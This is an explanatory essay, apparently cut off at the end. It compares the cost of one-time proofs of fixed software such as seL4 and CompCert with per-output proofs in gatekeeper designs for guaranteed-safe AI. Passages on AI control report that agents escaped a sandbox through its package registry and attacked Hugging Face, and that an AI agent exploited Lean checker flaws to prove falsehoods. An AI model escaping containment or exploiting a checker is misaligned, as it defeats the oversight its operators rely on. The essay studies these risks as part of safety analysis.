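# One-time proofs of fixed software and repeated proofs of AI outputs: how the costs compare

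## What is proved once and what would be proved each time

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program, or another engineered system, does what a written specification requires. Unlike testing, which tries only a selection of inputs, a proof covers every input. The method has a reputation for being expensive, and its best-known successes are compact pieces of infrastructure, such as the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. Specialists spent years on each, but after that anyone could run the software as often as they liked without a new proof.

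Some AI researchers now want to apply the same discipline to AI systems. In the strictest version, nothing an AI system produces takes effect until a small, trusted program has checked a proof that the output is safe. Advocates rightly cite seL4 as a sign that serious proofs are possible, but it is a much poorer guide to cost. The seL4 team needed one proof of one program, while a system that proves every output needs a new proof each time. Its total cost therefore depends on the cost of a single proof, how long the proof takes to find, and how often anyone uses the thing it covers.

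### The larger of two numbers

Here is a complete verified program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. It returns the larger of two whole numbers, an exercise from *Software Specification*, Técnico Lisboa's university course notes.

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a < b { m := b; } else { m := a; }
}
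```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the formal specification, which states mathematically what the program must satisfy. The result must be at least as large as each input, and it must be one of the inputs. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it there would be a valid proof for a useless program that returns |a| + |b|, which gives 8 for the inputs 3 and 5.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and "proof artifacts", which are any extra text the verifier needs to confirm that the implementation meets the specification. Max needs no extra text. If a is less than b, the program returns b, which is larger than a. Otherwise it returns a, which is at least as large as b. Finding that argument is called proof search, and for Max the verifier does it automatically. In larger Dafny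 programs, a person or an AI has to add hints that guide the prover but are not executed when the program runs. In Lean, another proof language, the author writes a script of proof steps. The search can fail in either language, and Dafny will not compile the program until it succeeds.

Proof checking means confirming that each step of a finished proof follows from the ones before. It takes no ingenuity, and a very short program can do it. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, puts the length at 300 lines of Python. Proposals for proving AI outputs rely heavily on the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one, because it means that nobody has to trust the person or system that found the proof.

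If a large neural network that nobody can analyse replaced the code of Max, it could output 5 for the inputs 3 and 5 and attach the note "second input, and 3 is less than 5". A small program can confirm both halves of the note. The note is a certificate, a piece of evidence attached to one output that a simple checker can verify. It covers only 3 and 5, so the next question needs a new certificate, whereas the Dafny proof covers every pair of whole numbers. But a fact about one pair is a smaller thing to prove than a fact about all pairs, so each new proof need not take much work.

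### Kernels and compilers

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where no other software can contain its mistakes. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that as much code as possible is kept out of privileged mode. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. Its developers report in *seL4* that they proved the C code always follows an abstract description of what the kernel should do.

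They illustrate the advantage over testing with a fragment of C that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and y by x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, together run every line without revealing an error. But the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1.

The proof of the kernel leaves no such gaps because of how the team modelled the programs that run on top of it. In the model, a user program may change any memory it can access, in any way. The theorem therefore covers every later run, even with programs installed years afterwards, whether they are well behaved, buggy or malicious.

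A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has the same kind of theorem, with programs as the inputs. Whenever CompCert translates a program successfully, the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies. A programmer who compiles a new program gets this guarantee without a new proof.

The "for all" has limits. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct, and when developers change the kernel, somebody has to repair the proof (work called upkeep here). Between changes, though, the code can run any number of times without further proof. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how Amazon engineers rebuilt the code that decides who may access what in the company's cloud. Before deployment, they compared its behaviour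 with the old system's on 10<sup>15</sup> samples from production to check that they had specified the right thing. Even a very expensive proof costs next to nothing per request when spread over traffic on that scale.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and its gate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual definition of guaranteed-safe AI, which is a system with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including uncertainty. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Max doesn't need a world model, because its specification covers only inputs and outputs. A requirement that no power line should overheat is about the world, so proving that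 it is met requires a description of the grid.

In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action, or a probability distribution over actions. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. A full proof is the strongest evidence, but a sound upper bound on the probability of failure also counts.

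*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a "gatekeeper" design for a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with electricity grid balancing among the possible applications. Suppose an AI system proposes to cut a gas plant's output by 40 megawatts for the next half hour and make up the difference from batteries. The world model gives the load on each line under a range of demand and weather conditions. The specification might require the chance of an overload to stay below one in a million. A second AI model searches for a proof that the plan meets this bound. It may try many times, and nobody needs to trust it, because a formally verified checker examines any finished proof. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper sends the order to the plant. If no valid proof is found in time, a more cautious backup policy takes over. Half an hour later, demand has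 changed and the proof no longer applies.

Guaranteed-safe AI may not need a new proof for every output. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the verifier must approve any output before it reaches the world, but their formal definition applies to a policy, which is the entire decision rule, and they accept verification in advance as well as during operation. Proving the policy once would be like the one-time proof of seL4, whereas proving each action would require repeated proofs. They also expect that, with some approaches, each new AI system should take much less work to verify once good specifications and scalable methods exist. That is plausible for the specifications and tools, but finding each new proof would still take work, and they give no figures for the reduction they expect.

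### Answers, actions, programs and controllers

How often a new proof is needed depends on what the gate checks. An answer such as a diagnosis and treatment plan rests on one patient's symptoms, so the next patient needs a new answer and a new proof. A proved mathematical theorem is an exception, since people can go on citing it forever, but few questions put to an AI system are of that kind. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that society can demand safety proofs for recommended actions even from AI systems whose workings nobody understands, with checks in real time where necessary. A proof about a single action is even less reusable than one about an answer, because it has no further use once the plant has followed the order or the DNA synthesiser has made the requested sequence.

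If an AI system translates an old C program into Rust, a language with stronger protection against memory errors, and proves that the two programs behave alike, the owner can run the Rust version for years on that single proof. Tegmark bases a strategy on this, in which neural networks write verified programs that are then deployed in place of the networks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that a proof is harder to game than a test suite, because the AI system has to establish correctness for all cases, including those nobody thought to test.

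The remaining kind of output is a controller, software that steers a vehicle or runs part of a power grid for months. A controller that issues one command a second issues 2,592,000 in thirty days. Requiring a proof before each command would take that many proofs, while requiring a proof of the controller before it is used takes only one. That single proof is far harder to find because it has to hold in every situation the controller might meet. Dalrymple argues for checking during operation because covering all the cases in advance can require exponential computation.

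A compromise between the two is to approve a controller for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shortening the period makes each proof easier but requires more proofs, while lengthening it gives errors in the world model more chances to undermine the result. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε at one in ten thousand and n at ten thousand, the bound is about 37 percent, so a proof can lose most of its value even if the controller hasn't changed.

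Proofs about programs and controllers can therefore be reused, which is mostly not true of proofs about individual answers and actions. The ARIA programme has moved partly toward work whose proofs can be reused. In the 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to produce verified artifacts, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann's reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the resilience of society, not reuse, but the change makes the economics of seL4 a better comparison than it was for the original design. The comparison is still imperfect because the intended artifacts still include decision support, where each recommendation may need its own guarantee.

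### Three costs under one name

People speak of a "verification tax" as if it were a single number. It covers at least three, and they can move independently.

One is building effort, which is how much more work it takes to produce verified software than ordinary software. The LessWrong post *please measure verification burden* proposes measuring this as the effort of proving a program divided by the effort of writing it with minimal quality checks. If an AI agent uses 100 tokens (the units of text that language models process) to write a program and 1,000 to prove it, the burden is 10. The post gives a burden of 5 for seL4, based on human labour instead of tokens. It also separates one-time effort, such as verifying a module of an operating system, from recurring effort, such as repairing the proof when the module changes.

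Verification can also carry a performance penalty. seL4 performs about as well as comparable unverified kernels, but *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) describes two file systems written in Cogent, a language designed for verification, that moved data as fast as handwritten C while putting roughly twice the load on the processor. Neither result measures the work of finding a proof. The seL4 proof is some 200,000 lines in separate files that the processor never runs, so the kernel could require about 20 person-years of proof work and still have almost no speed penalty. Its speed is therefore not evidence that verification takes little work.

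Proving each output also adds a delay before the output can be used. For seL4 the delay came before release, so no user waited for it. When every output needs a fresh proof, the user waits while the proof is found. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tested AI models on proofs about systems code in Rust, recorded averages of 7.2 minutes per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.3 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded more often. On mathematical theorems that a single call had failed to prove, *VERITAS* (2026) needed 187 or 299 seconds per theorem, depending on the model, though a complete run over the benchmark cost less than a cent per theorem. A software team can wait five minutes for a proof, but the controller with one command a second cannot.

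*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) uses "verification tax" in yet another sense, to mean the cost of automated testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. Those checks and rework do recur with every AI-written change, but they include no formal proof, so figures for them should not be compared with figures for seL4.

The historical figures have other limits as evidence. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, from Galois, a company that does such work for clients, points out that seL4 and CompCert were research efforts, so their costs don't show what a customer would have agreed to pay. The labour has also changed. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that generative AI has changed the cost of producing candidate proofs but not, by itself, the cost of trusting them, and that at AI speed verification stops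 being overhead and becomes what makes the output usable. If so, the old figures may be far too high for finding proofs but still about right for deciding what to prove. That leaves the question of which figures carry over to a system that has to prove each output.

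## Theory: when the cost of a proof can be spread over many uses

Suppose a grid company runs 2,000 large batteries. A battery is damaged if its charge falls below 10 megawatt-hours or rises above 90. Each battery receives one command a minute, which changes its charge by at most 1 megawatt-hour, so the fleet receives about a billion commands a year. The company wants a proof that no command will ever push a battery out of its safe range.

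The company can protect its batteries in three ways. It can prove the artifact, which means writing a conventional control program and proving that it never issues a bad command, much as the seL4 team proved its kernel correct. It can prove each output, which means letting an unverified AI system choose the commands and requiring a proof with each one. Or it can prove the gate, which means placing a small program between the AI system and the batteries to block bad commands, and proving only that program. The costs of these three designs are structured very differently.

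### Cost per use

For the proved artifact, let F be the cost of the first proof, m the number of later changes to the program, U the upkeep after each change and N the number of uses. The cost per use is

(F + mU) / N

As an invented example, suppose the first proof costs $10 million, and each year the company makes fifty changes at $100,000 each and the software runs a billion commands. The average cost is 1.5 cents per command after the first year and 1 cent after the second. It can't fall below half a cent while changes continue at that rate, but it shrinks toward zero if they stop.

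Proving each output also involves some shared spending, on the specification, the world model and the checker. Call this G. Every attempt then costs g to generate a command, s to search for a proof and k to check it. If a share p of attempts succeeds, an accepted command takes 1/p attempts on average, and if the company can use each accepted command R times, the cost per use is

G/N + (g + s + k) / (pR)

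Let G be $5 million, g and k 1 cent each, and s 48 cents. An attempt costs 50 cents. If one attempt in four succeeds, an accepted command costs $2.

| Uses of each accepted command (R) | Cost per use |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.005 |
| 10 | 20.5 cents |
| 200 | 1.5 cents |
| 10,000 | 0.52 cents |

Proving each output breaks even with the proved program at 200 uses. In general, the break-even number of uses is N(g + s + k) / (p(F + mU − G)), provided that G is smaller than F + mU. Otherwise, no amount of reuse makes proving each output cheaper.

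A proof can be reused even though a battery's charge is different every minute, because one proof can cover a range of charges. For example, it can establish that charging by 1 megawatt-hour is safe whenever the battery holds between 40 and 60 megawatt-hours. The company can then use that command again, without a new proof, whenever the charge is in that range. A wider range allows more reuse but usually takes a harder proof. A one-time proof is the extreme case, in which a single proof covers every command in every condition. R then equals N, and the formula has the same form as the one for fixed software.

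Proving each output can cost less than proving the program once. The company saves $10 million, net of G, by not proving the control program, which is enough to pay for 5 million accepted commands at $2 each. At these prices, individual proofs cost less for anyone who needs fewer than 5 million different outputs, even if no output ever recurs. A hospital that wants 10,000 treatment plans a year would pay $20,000 a year for individual proofs, so it would be foolish to spend millions on a universal proof about treatment plans.

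The division by p is easy to overlook. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, reports both the cost of an attempt and the cost of a success. The cost of a success is the total number of input tokens a model consumed divided by the number of issues it resolved. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was 389,000 tokens in one setting and 517,000 in another, a wider gap than in the cost of an attempt.

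The formula for outputs has no separate term for upkeep, but the company still has to do it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* notes that a change in requirements means redoing much of the verification. If the manufacturer narrows the safe range to between 15 and 85, the stored proofs no longer establish what the company needs. R therefore cannot exceed the number of uses between two such changes, and the company incurs part of G again after each one.

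### Refusals and deadlines

The formula gives the cost of each proved output but does not count safe outputs that never get a proof. Suppose the AI system has a one-in-two chance of success at each attempt for half of all requests, and no chance for the other half. One attempt at each of 100 requests costs $50 and yields 25 proved outputs, or $2 apiece. Allowing up to four attempts yields about 47 but costs $147, or $3.13 apiece, because most of the extra spending goes on requests that can't succeed. So p depends on how many attempts the operator allows as well as on the AI system.

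About 53 of the 100 requests still end in refusal. If 20 of those outputs were safe and each was worth $10, the operator has lost $200, which is more than the cost of the search. Because a gate that refuses everything is safe but useless, a cost comparison has to include this loss.

Time limits can lower p further. A battery command is due within a minute. If its proof took the three to five minutes that *VERITAS* averaged on mathematical theorems, it would almost never arrive in time, and p would be close to zero however cheap the search. Running ten searches at once helps only if some of them can finish in time. If each has a one-in-four chance of success and they fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or 94 percent, but an accepted output costs about $5.30 instead of $2. If every search takes three minutes, all ten miss the deadline.

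In Dalrymple's gatekeeper design, somebody has to establish beforehand that the backup policy is safe in every situation where it might take over. So even a system that proves each output probably also needs a one-time proof.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

In the example, s is 48 times k, and there are good reasons to expect such a gap. A checker reads a proof once from beginning to end, so its work can grow in proportion to the proof's length. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out. If proofs were strings of zeros and ones, there would be about 1.1 trillion candidates of length 40, while checking the right one would take about 40 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to shorten the search by splitting a proof into subgoals. Two separate halves of length 20 have only about 2.1 million candidates between them.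 But splitting a proof this way requires knowing which statement to aim for at the halfway point, and that can be the hardest part.

The P versus NP problem asks whether the gap is unavoidable, or whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and seconds to check. They report that the question was still open in late November 2026 and that most computer scientists expect the gap to be real. They add that even a proof that the gap isn't real might not provide a method fast enough to use.

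Sharper results exist for particular proof systems. Most modern satisfiability solvers, the programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, are based on a system called Resolution. Its one rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) shows that unless P equals NP, no algorithm can reliably find a Resolution proof in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest proof. A short proof may therefore exist but be infeasible to find. *Automating Cutting Planes is NP-Hard* (2020) extends the result to a system that reasons with inequalities, which is closer to what a battery operator would use. It also lists systems in which search is efficient for proofs of a restricted form. An operator who can write the specification so that such proofs suffice may get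 a much lower s.

These theorems concern the worst case, and ordinary cases can be far easier. Tegmark and Omohundro note that solvers already do very well on practical problems despite the exponential number of possibilities. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, goes further, saying that AI and other advances in computing have delivered most of the good consequences people hoped for from P = NP, without settling the mathematical question. Theory therefore gives a reason to expect s to exceed k, but the values of both for treatment plans or battery commands have to come from experiments.

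### Undecidability and a gate that may refuse

Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, work out what this result actually implies about guaranteed safety, which critics of formal verification sometimes conclude is impossible. Π₁ and Σ₁ are logicians' labels for two kinds of statement. One example can establish a Σ₁ statement, such as "some input breaks this program". A Π₁ statement, such as "no input breaks this program", is about all inputs, so a list of harmless examples establishes it only if the list is known to be complete.

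They model an AI prover as a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a checker tests them, up to some limit. When the loop returns yes, the answer is correct. But if the underlying question is undecidable, the loop reaches its limit without an answer on infinitely many problems that have a solution, however good the model is. A better model only proposes the right candidates earlier. A thousand failures alone don't show whether no proof exists or the next candidate would have worked.

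Undecidability does not rule out a gate that is allowed to refuse some safe outputs. Such a gate only has to reject every output that lacks a valid proof, not sort every output correctly into safe and unsafe. Undecidability therefore adds to the refusals but does not let a dangerous output through.

Turing's theorem also does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the bad event. Suppose the control program charges a battery only when it holds at most 89 megawatt-hours, discharges it only when it holds at least 11, and otherwise leaves it idle. The battery starts at 50, which is within the safe range, and no permitted command can take it out of that range. Together, these two facts prove that the battery stays in range however many commands the program issues.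 Some safe programs have no proof in a given formal system, but Steve Omohundro argues in a comment on the LessWrong post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

That reply is convincing for control programs but weaker for the outputs of an AI system, which the engineers do not write. The engineers can still require battery commands in a fixed format that keeps the proofs easy. Undecidability then never comes up, because working out the charge one minute ahead takes a single addition. A hospital has much less freedom to simplify the cases it receives.

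### AI provers and a cache of checked proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro answer the objection that this is too much work by proposing that a powerful AI system search for the proofs. They add that checking proofs need not slow computers down, because an operating system could keep a cache of the proofs it has already checked and so verify each piece of code only the first time it runs.

The cache works very well for code. If a control program runs a billion times a year and each check costs 1 cent, checking it before every run costs $10 million a year, while checking it once and caching the result costs 1 cent. The formula above already assumes something like a cache, because dividing k by R makes sense only if the system keeps a record of what it has checked.

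If the billion commands are all different, the same cache is useless because the system never looks up an entry again, and the company would pay $2 billion for the year. Even when commands recur, storing a completed check doesn't reduce the cost of finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed the cache in answer to a question about running verified code, and it works well there. It doesn't help with the safety proofs they also want for individual actions, unless the same action recurs under the same conditions.

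Handing the search to AI lowers the cost of both designs. If AI made every item in the two formulas ten times cheaper, the break-even point would still be 200 uses. Proving each output becomes more competitive only if the cost of searching for small, one-off proofs falls faster than the cost of searching for large, general ones. That could happen, but general progress in theorem proving doesn't guarantee it.

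Reusing parts of proofs is more promising. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to build large libraries of subroutines that come with proofs. Similarly, the company could prove once that any command moving the charge by at most 1 megawatt-hour is safe when the charge is between 11 and 89. Even if a particular command never recurred, its proof would need only a reference to that result and a comparison of two numbers. Most of the effort would again go into a one-time proof.

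### Proof-carrying output

Some researchers accept that each output needs its own proof and design systems to supply one. They draw on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to AI answers and calls it proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a condition φ that a computer can decide, and an answer y to an input x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns y with a machine-checkable proof. Before acting on y, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer and proof in an append-only ledger. Avni, Dolev and colleagues built examples for tax computation, autonomous-vehicle rules and the transparency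 of recommendations.

They also propose that regulators publish small language models trained on standard pairs of scenarios and proofs. In the cost formula, this means spending more on G to reduce s and raise p, which makes sense when many users face the same rules. The framework excludes free-form prose and doesn't address whether the inputs are authentic or the specification is right.

Because φ is decidable, a gate could in principle evaluate it directly, without a proof. For a simple tax return, repeating the calculation may take less work than finding and checking a proof about it. A certificate saves work only if checking it takes less work than evaluating φ, though it can have other uses, such as the audit trail that Avni and colleagues want.

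*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) adds the option of keeping some of the data private. An operator fixes a policy in formal logic, and a compiler turns it into arithmetic in which zero means the policy holds. "The amount is 300 and the account is number 7" becomes (amount − 300)<sup>2</sup> + (account − 7)<sup>2</sup>, which is zero only if both parts are true. A payment of 310 to account 7 gives 100, so it fails. For "or", the compiler multiplies the terms instead of adding them. The AI agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof to its action, showing that the result is zero, and the receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails.

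The policy and the compiler are one-time work, but every action needs a fresh proof. Gabbay contrasts this approach with seL4, CompCert and proof-carrying code because the agent can remain a black box, and leaves measuring the work of producing the proofs to future benchmarks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives some idea of the scale from a related technology, systems that prove cryptographically that a neural network's computation ran correctly. In the two systems that report a baseline, proving made the computation roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower. Checking took between milliseconds and seconds across the systems compared. These proofs show that the output came from the stated computation, not that the output is safe. Producing them involves no open-ended search, so s can be large even when no such search is needed.

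### A theorem about complex outputs

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to show that proving each output is logically necessary. The paper argues that no fixed formal system can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain level of complexity, and concludes that AI systems should instead attach a specific proof to each output.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. Hasan encodes an input, the AI system's output and the policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies. The theorem is that if T is a sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, then T cannot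 prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough.

Suppose, for contradiction, that T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could then go through T's proofs one by one until it found a statement of this form, and print the x in it. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n more to write down n. For large n, x would therefore have a description much shorter than n bits, which contradicts T's proof that it has none.

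The theorem is correct, but it limits only proofs about complexity and so leaves open whether T can prove compliance. The argument doesn't depend on P, and without P the result is essentially one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. If the policy is that x must end in a zero, half of all strings comply, including very complex ones, and looking at the last digit is enough to prove it. T can prove P(x) in every such case even though it can't prove that K(x) is large. Hasan's corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a complexity bound, therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. For a policy that a program can decide, the corollary is false for any T that includes basic arithmetic, because such a system proves every true instance of a decidable relation. Kang and Kim rely on this fact in their own paper.

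If a policy is undecidable, some compliant outputs may have no proof in T. Attaching proofs to outputs does not get around this, because Hasan's verifier already takes a statement and a proof and confirms that the proof is valid in T, and a gate does the same with a proof about one output. If T contains no proof of P(x), the AI system has nothing to attach. A stronger formal system would prove some of these cases, but it too would be fixed and would have cases it could not prove.

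A more modest argument for proofs about individual outputs is that people can sometimes find them when nobody can find a proof covering all outputs. In that case F is very large or infinite, which the cost formula already accounts for.

Relying on one fixed checker also carries a practical risk. Kang and Kim report that version 4.32.1 of Lean fixed a flaw in the program that checks its proofs, which someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more that adversarial testing by AI had found, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two separate ways of proving a falsehood. A gate that accepts millions of candidate proofs from a capable AI system gives that system millions of chances to hit such a flaw. Kang and Kim suggest checking proofs again with an independent program, proving the checker itself correct, or keeping it small enough for people to inspect,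 each of which adds to G.

### Proving the gate

If the company has to trust one fixed program anyway, it could have that program check the commands directly. Omohundro concedes that proving properties of transformers, the networks behind current language models, is unlikely to be practical, and emphasizes gatekeepers between the network and its actions. For the batteries, a gatekeeper needs no proof from the AI system. It adds the proposed change to the current charge, checks that the result is between 10 and 90, and leaves the battery idle if it isn't. The company proves once that this program blocks every bad command.

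If H is the cost of proving the gate and keeping it proved, the cost per use is

H/N + (g + k) / p

with no term for search, and with k now the cost of the gate's own test. Let H be $2 million, and let nine commands in ten pass. Each accepted command then costs 0.2 cents for the proof and about 1.1 cents to generate, plus a negligible amount for the test. That is slightly less than the 1.5 cents for the proved control program, and no command has to recur.

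The saving depends on a quick test. For a probabilistic limit like the earlier one on power-line overloads, a simple calculation may not show whether an output meets the limit. The company can then go back to requiring a proof with each output, or it can give the gate a cruder rule that errs on the side of refusal. The cruder rule avoids the search but blocks more safe outputs.

Proving the gate also doesn't show that everything passes through it. In July 2026, according to Kang and Kim, AI agents on an OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Kang and Kim argue that a monitor replaces a claim about the program inside it with a claim about every path out. The battery company would have to show that no maintenance laptop or forgotten network connection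 can send a command around the gate, and show this again whenever somebody changes the network.

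## Project records: what seL4 and CompCert cost to prove and keep proved

The battery company's prices, $10 million for the first proof and $100,000 for each repair, are invented. The best real figures come from seL4, whose developers at the Australian research centre NICTA kept unusually full records. CompCert's records are less complete. Both projects' figures come from the people who did the work.

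### Twenty-five person-years

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives figures for its first proof, finished in 2009, on its *Proof Statistics* page. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs that checks every step). Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research and new tools. The team thought it could do the job again in under 10 person-years.

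*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives a later and more careful breakdown, which totals 22.7 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 of them. General tools and proof libraries took another 9, specifications took half a person-year, and the proof itself took 11. The first stage of the proof showed that a detailed design conforms to the abstract description of the kernel. It took 8 person-years, about 80 percent of which went into invariants. The second stage took 3 person-years and showed that the C code matches the design.

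On the seL4 mailing list, team member Toby (2015) called the 25 person-years a raw number and recommended the 2014 paper instead. Even in that paper, the largest entries are rough estimates. The team counted effort week by week only for some of the smaller, later proofs.

### Why the price per line varies

Published costs for seL4 range from $127 to about $700 per line of C. The highest figure is from *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, an early account by Klein, one of the kernel's developers. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a joint paper by NICTA researchers and the defence company General Dynamics, gives $200 to $400.

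| Price per line | Source | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| About $700 | Klein | All 25 person-years, including exploratory work that the final proof did not use |
| Under $350 | Klein | The 12 person-years spent on the kernel's own proof |
| About $230 | Klein | A forecast of 8 to 10 person-years for the same team and a similar kernel |
| $362 | Klein and colleagues, 2014 | All 22.7 person-years, including the tools and the writing of the kernel |
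| $127 | Klein and colleagues, 2014 | A forecast of 8 person-years for a new kernel and its proof |
| $200–400 | Potts and colleagues | From a forecast for repeating the work to roughly the price of the first correctness proof |

Differences in the work included don't explain all of the spread in price per line. The $362 figure is about half the $700 figure, but the recorded effort is only a tenth lower. At 8,700 lines, $700 implies about $244,000 per person-year and $362 about $139,000, so the two papers must have valued labour or counted lines differently. Person-years are therefore the safer unit for comparing the projects.

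The blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* gives a cost of under $400 per line, excluding one-off tools and libraries, but the $362 in the paper it relies on includes 9 person-years of work on them. Without that work, the same arithmetic gives about $218. Of these prices, only the top of the $200–400 range is high enough to cover any of the later security proofs, which cost another $78 per line.

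The forecasts warrant the most caution because they assume an experienced team with its tools already built, and the people who made them had good reason to expect the next kernel to go better.

### An unverified kernel and a certified one

The seL4 team's estimates of the kernel's cost relative to an ordinary kernel include factors of two, two to three, and five. All of them can be reconstructed from the same records.

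Three figures can stand for the effort of building an ordinary kernel. Writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the amount of code, gives 4 for a conventionally developed seL4. Pistachio, an unverified kernel from the same family built by experienced researchers at Karlsruhe, took about 6. The forecast of 8 person-years for a new verified kernel is twice the SLOCCount estimate. The first proof, at 20.5 person-years with tools, is about five times that estimate. The proof without the tools, plus writing the kernel, comes to 13.7 person-years, or 2.3 times Pistachio.

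The burden of 5 in the LessWrong post on verification burden also matches the ratio of the 11.5 person-years spent on seL4-specific specification and proof to the 2.2 spent writing the kernel. Including work on the tools raises the ratio to 9, so applying "a factor of five" to AI requires knowing whether the tools already exist.

The 6 person-years for Pistachio also exclude the later work of finding bugs, which a verified kernel mostly avoids. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before the second stage of the proof began in earnest, and the proof then revealed another 144.

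The seL4 proof cost less than conventional certification would have, according to an industry rule of thumb. The rule puts level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, at $1,000 per line. That would be $8.7 million for seL4, whose proof cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line. (The team's 2009 paper gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which the 2014 paper corrects as a typo.) The seL4 proof also formally links the design to the code, which even level 7, the highest, doesn't require.

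Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair. The Common Criteria mostly concern security properties, not full correctness, and verification is only one part of certification. A company that had proved its kernel would still have to pay for an evaluation. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a proof need not cost more for customers who already buy very expensive assurance. For everyone else, Klein judged that the approach "does not lend itself to casual software development".

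### CompCert's smaller bill

*Verifying a compiler*, a set of conference slides (Leroy, 2011), reports that the formally verified part of CompCert took 4 person-years and 50,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Two years earlier, the figures were about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 14 percent defined the compiler's algorithms and 76 percent proved them correct.

The two projects had similar output per person-year, with 12,500 lines for CompCert and about 10,000 for seL4, counting tools. They differ far more in how much proof each line of program needed. seL4 has over 20 lines of proof for every line of C, while the earlier CompCert figures imply between five and six for every line of compiler. Lines in different proof assistants are only loosely comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Leroy's team wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, so they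 didn't have to connect the proof to separate C code. A compiler also works in a series of passes that can each have their own proof, whereas the functions of a microkernel constantly depend on one another.

So the length of a program is a poor guide to how much work it takes to prove it correct. An AI system that writes its own programs could choose the language and structure, as Leroy did, and might get the lower ratio, but it would not have that choice if it had to prove things about somebody else's grid control software.

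### How effort grows

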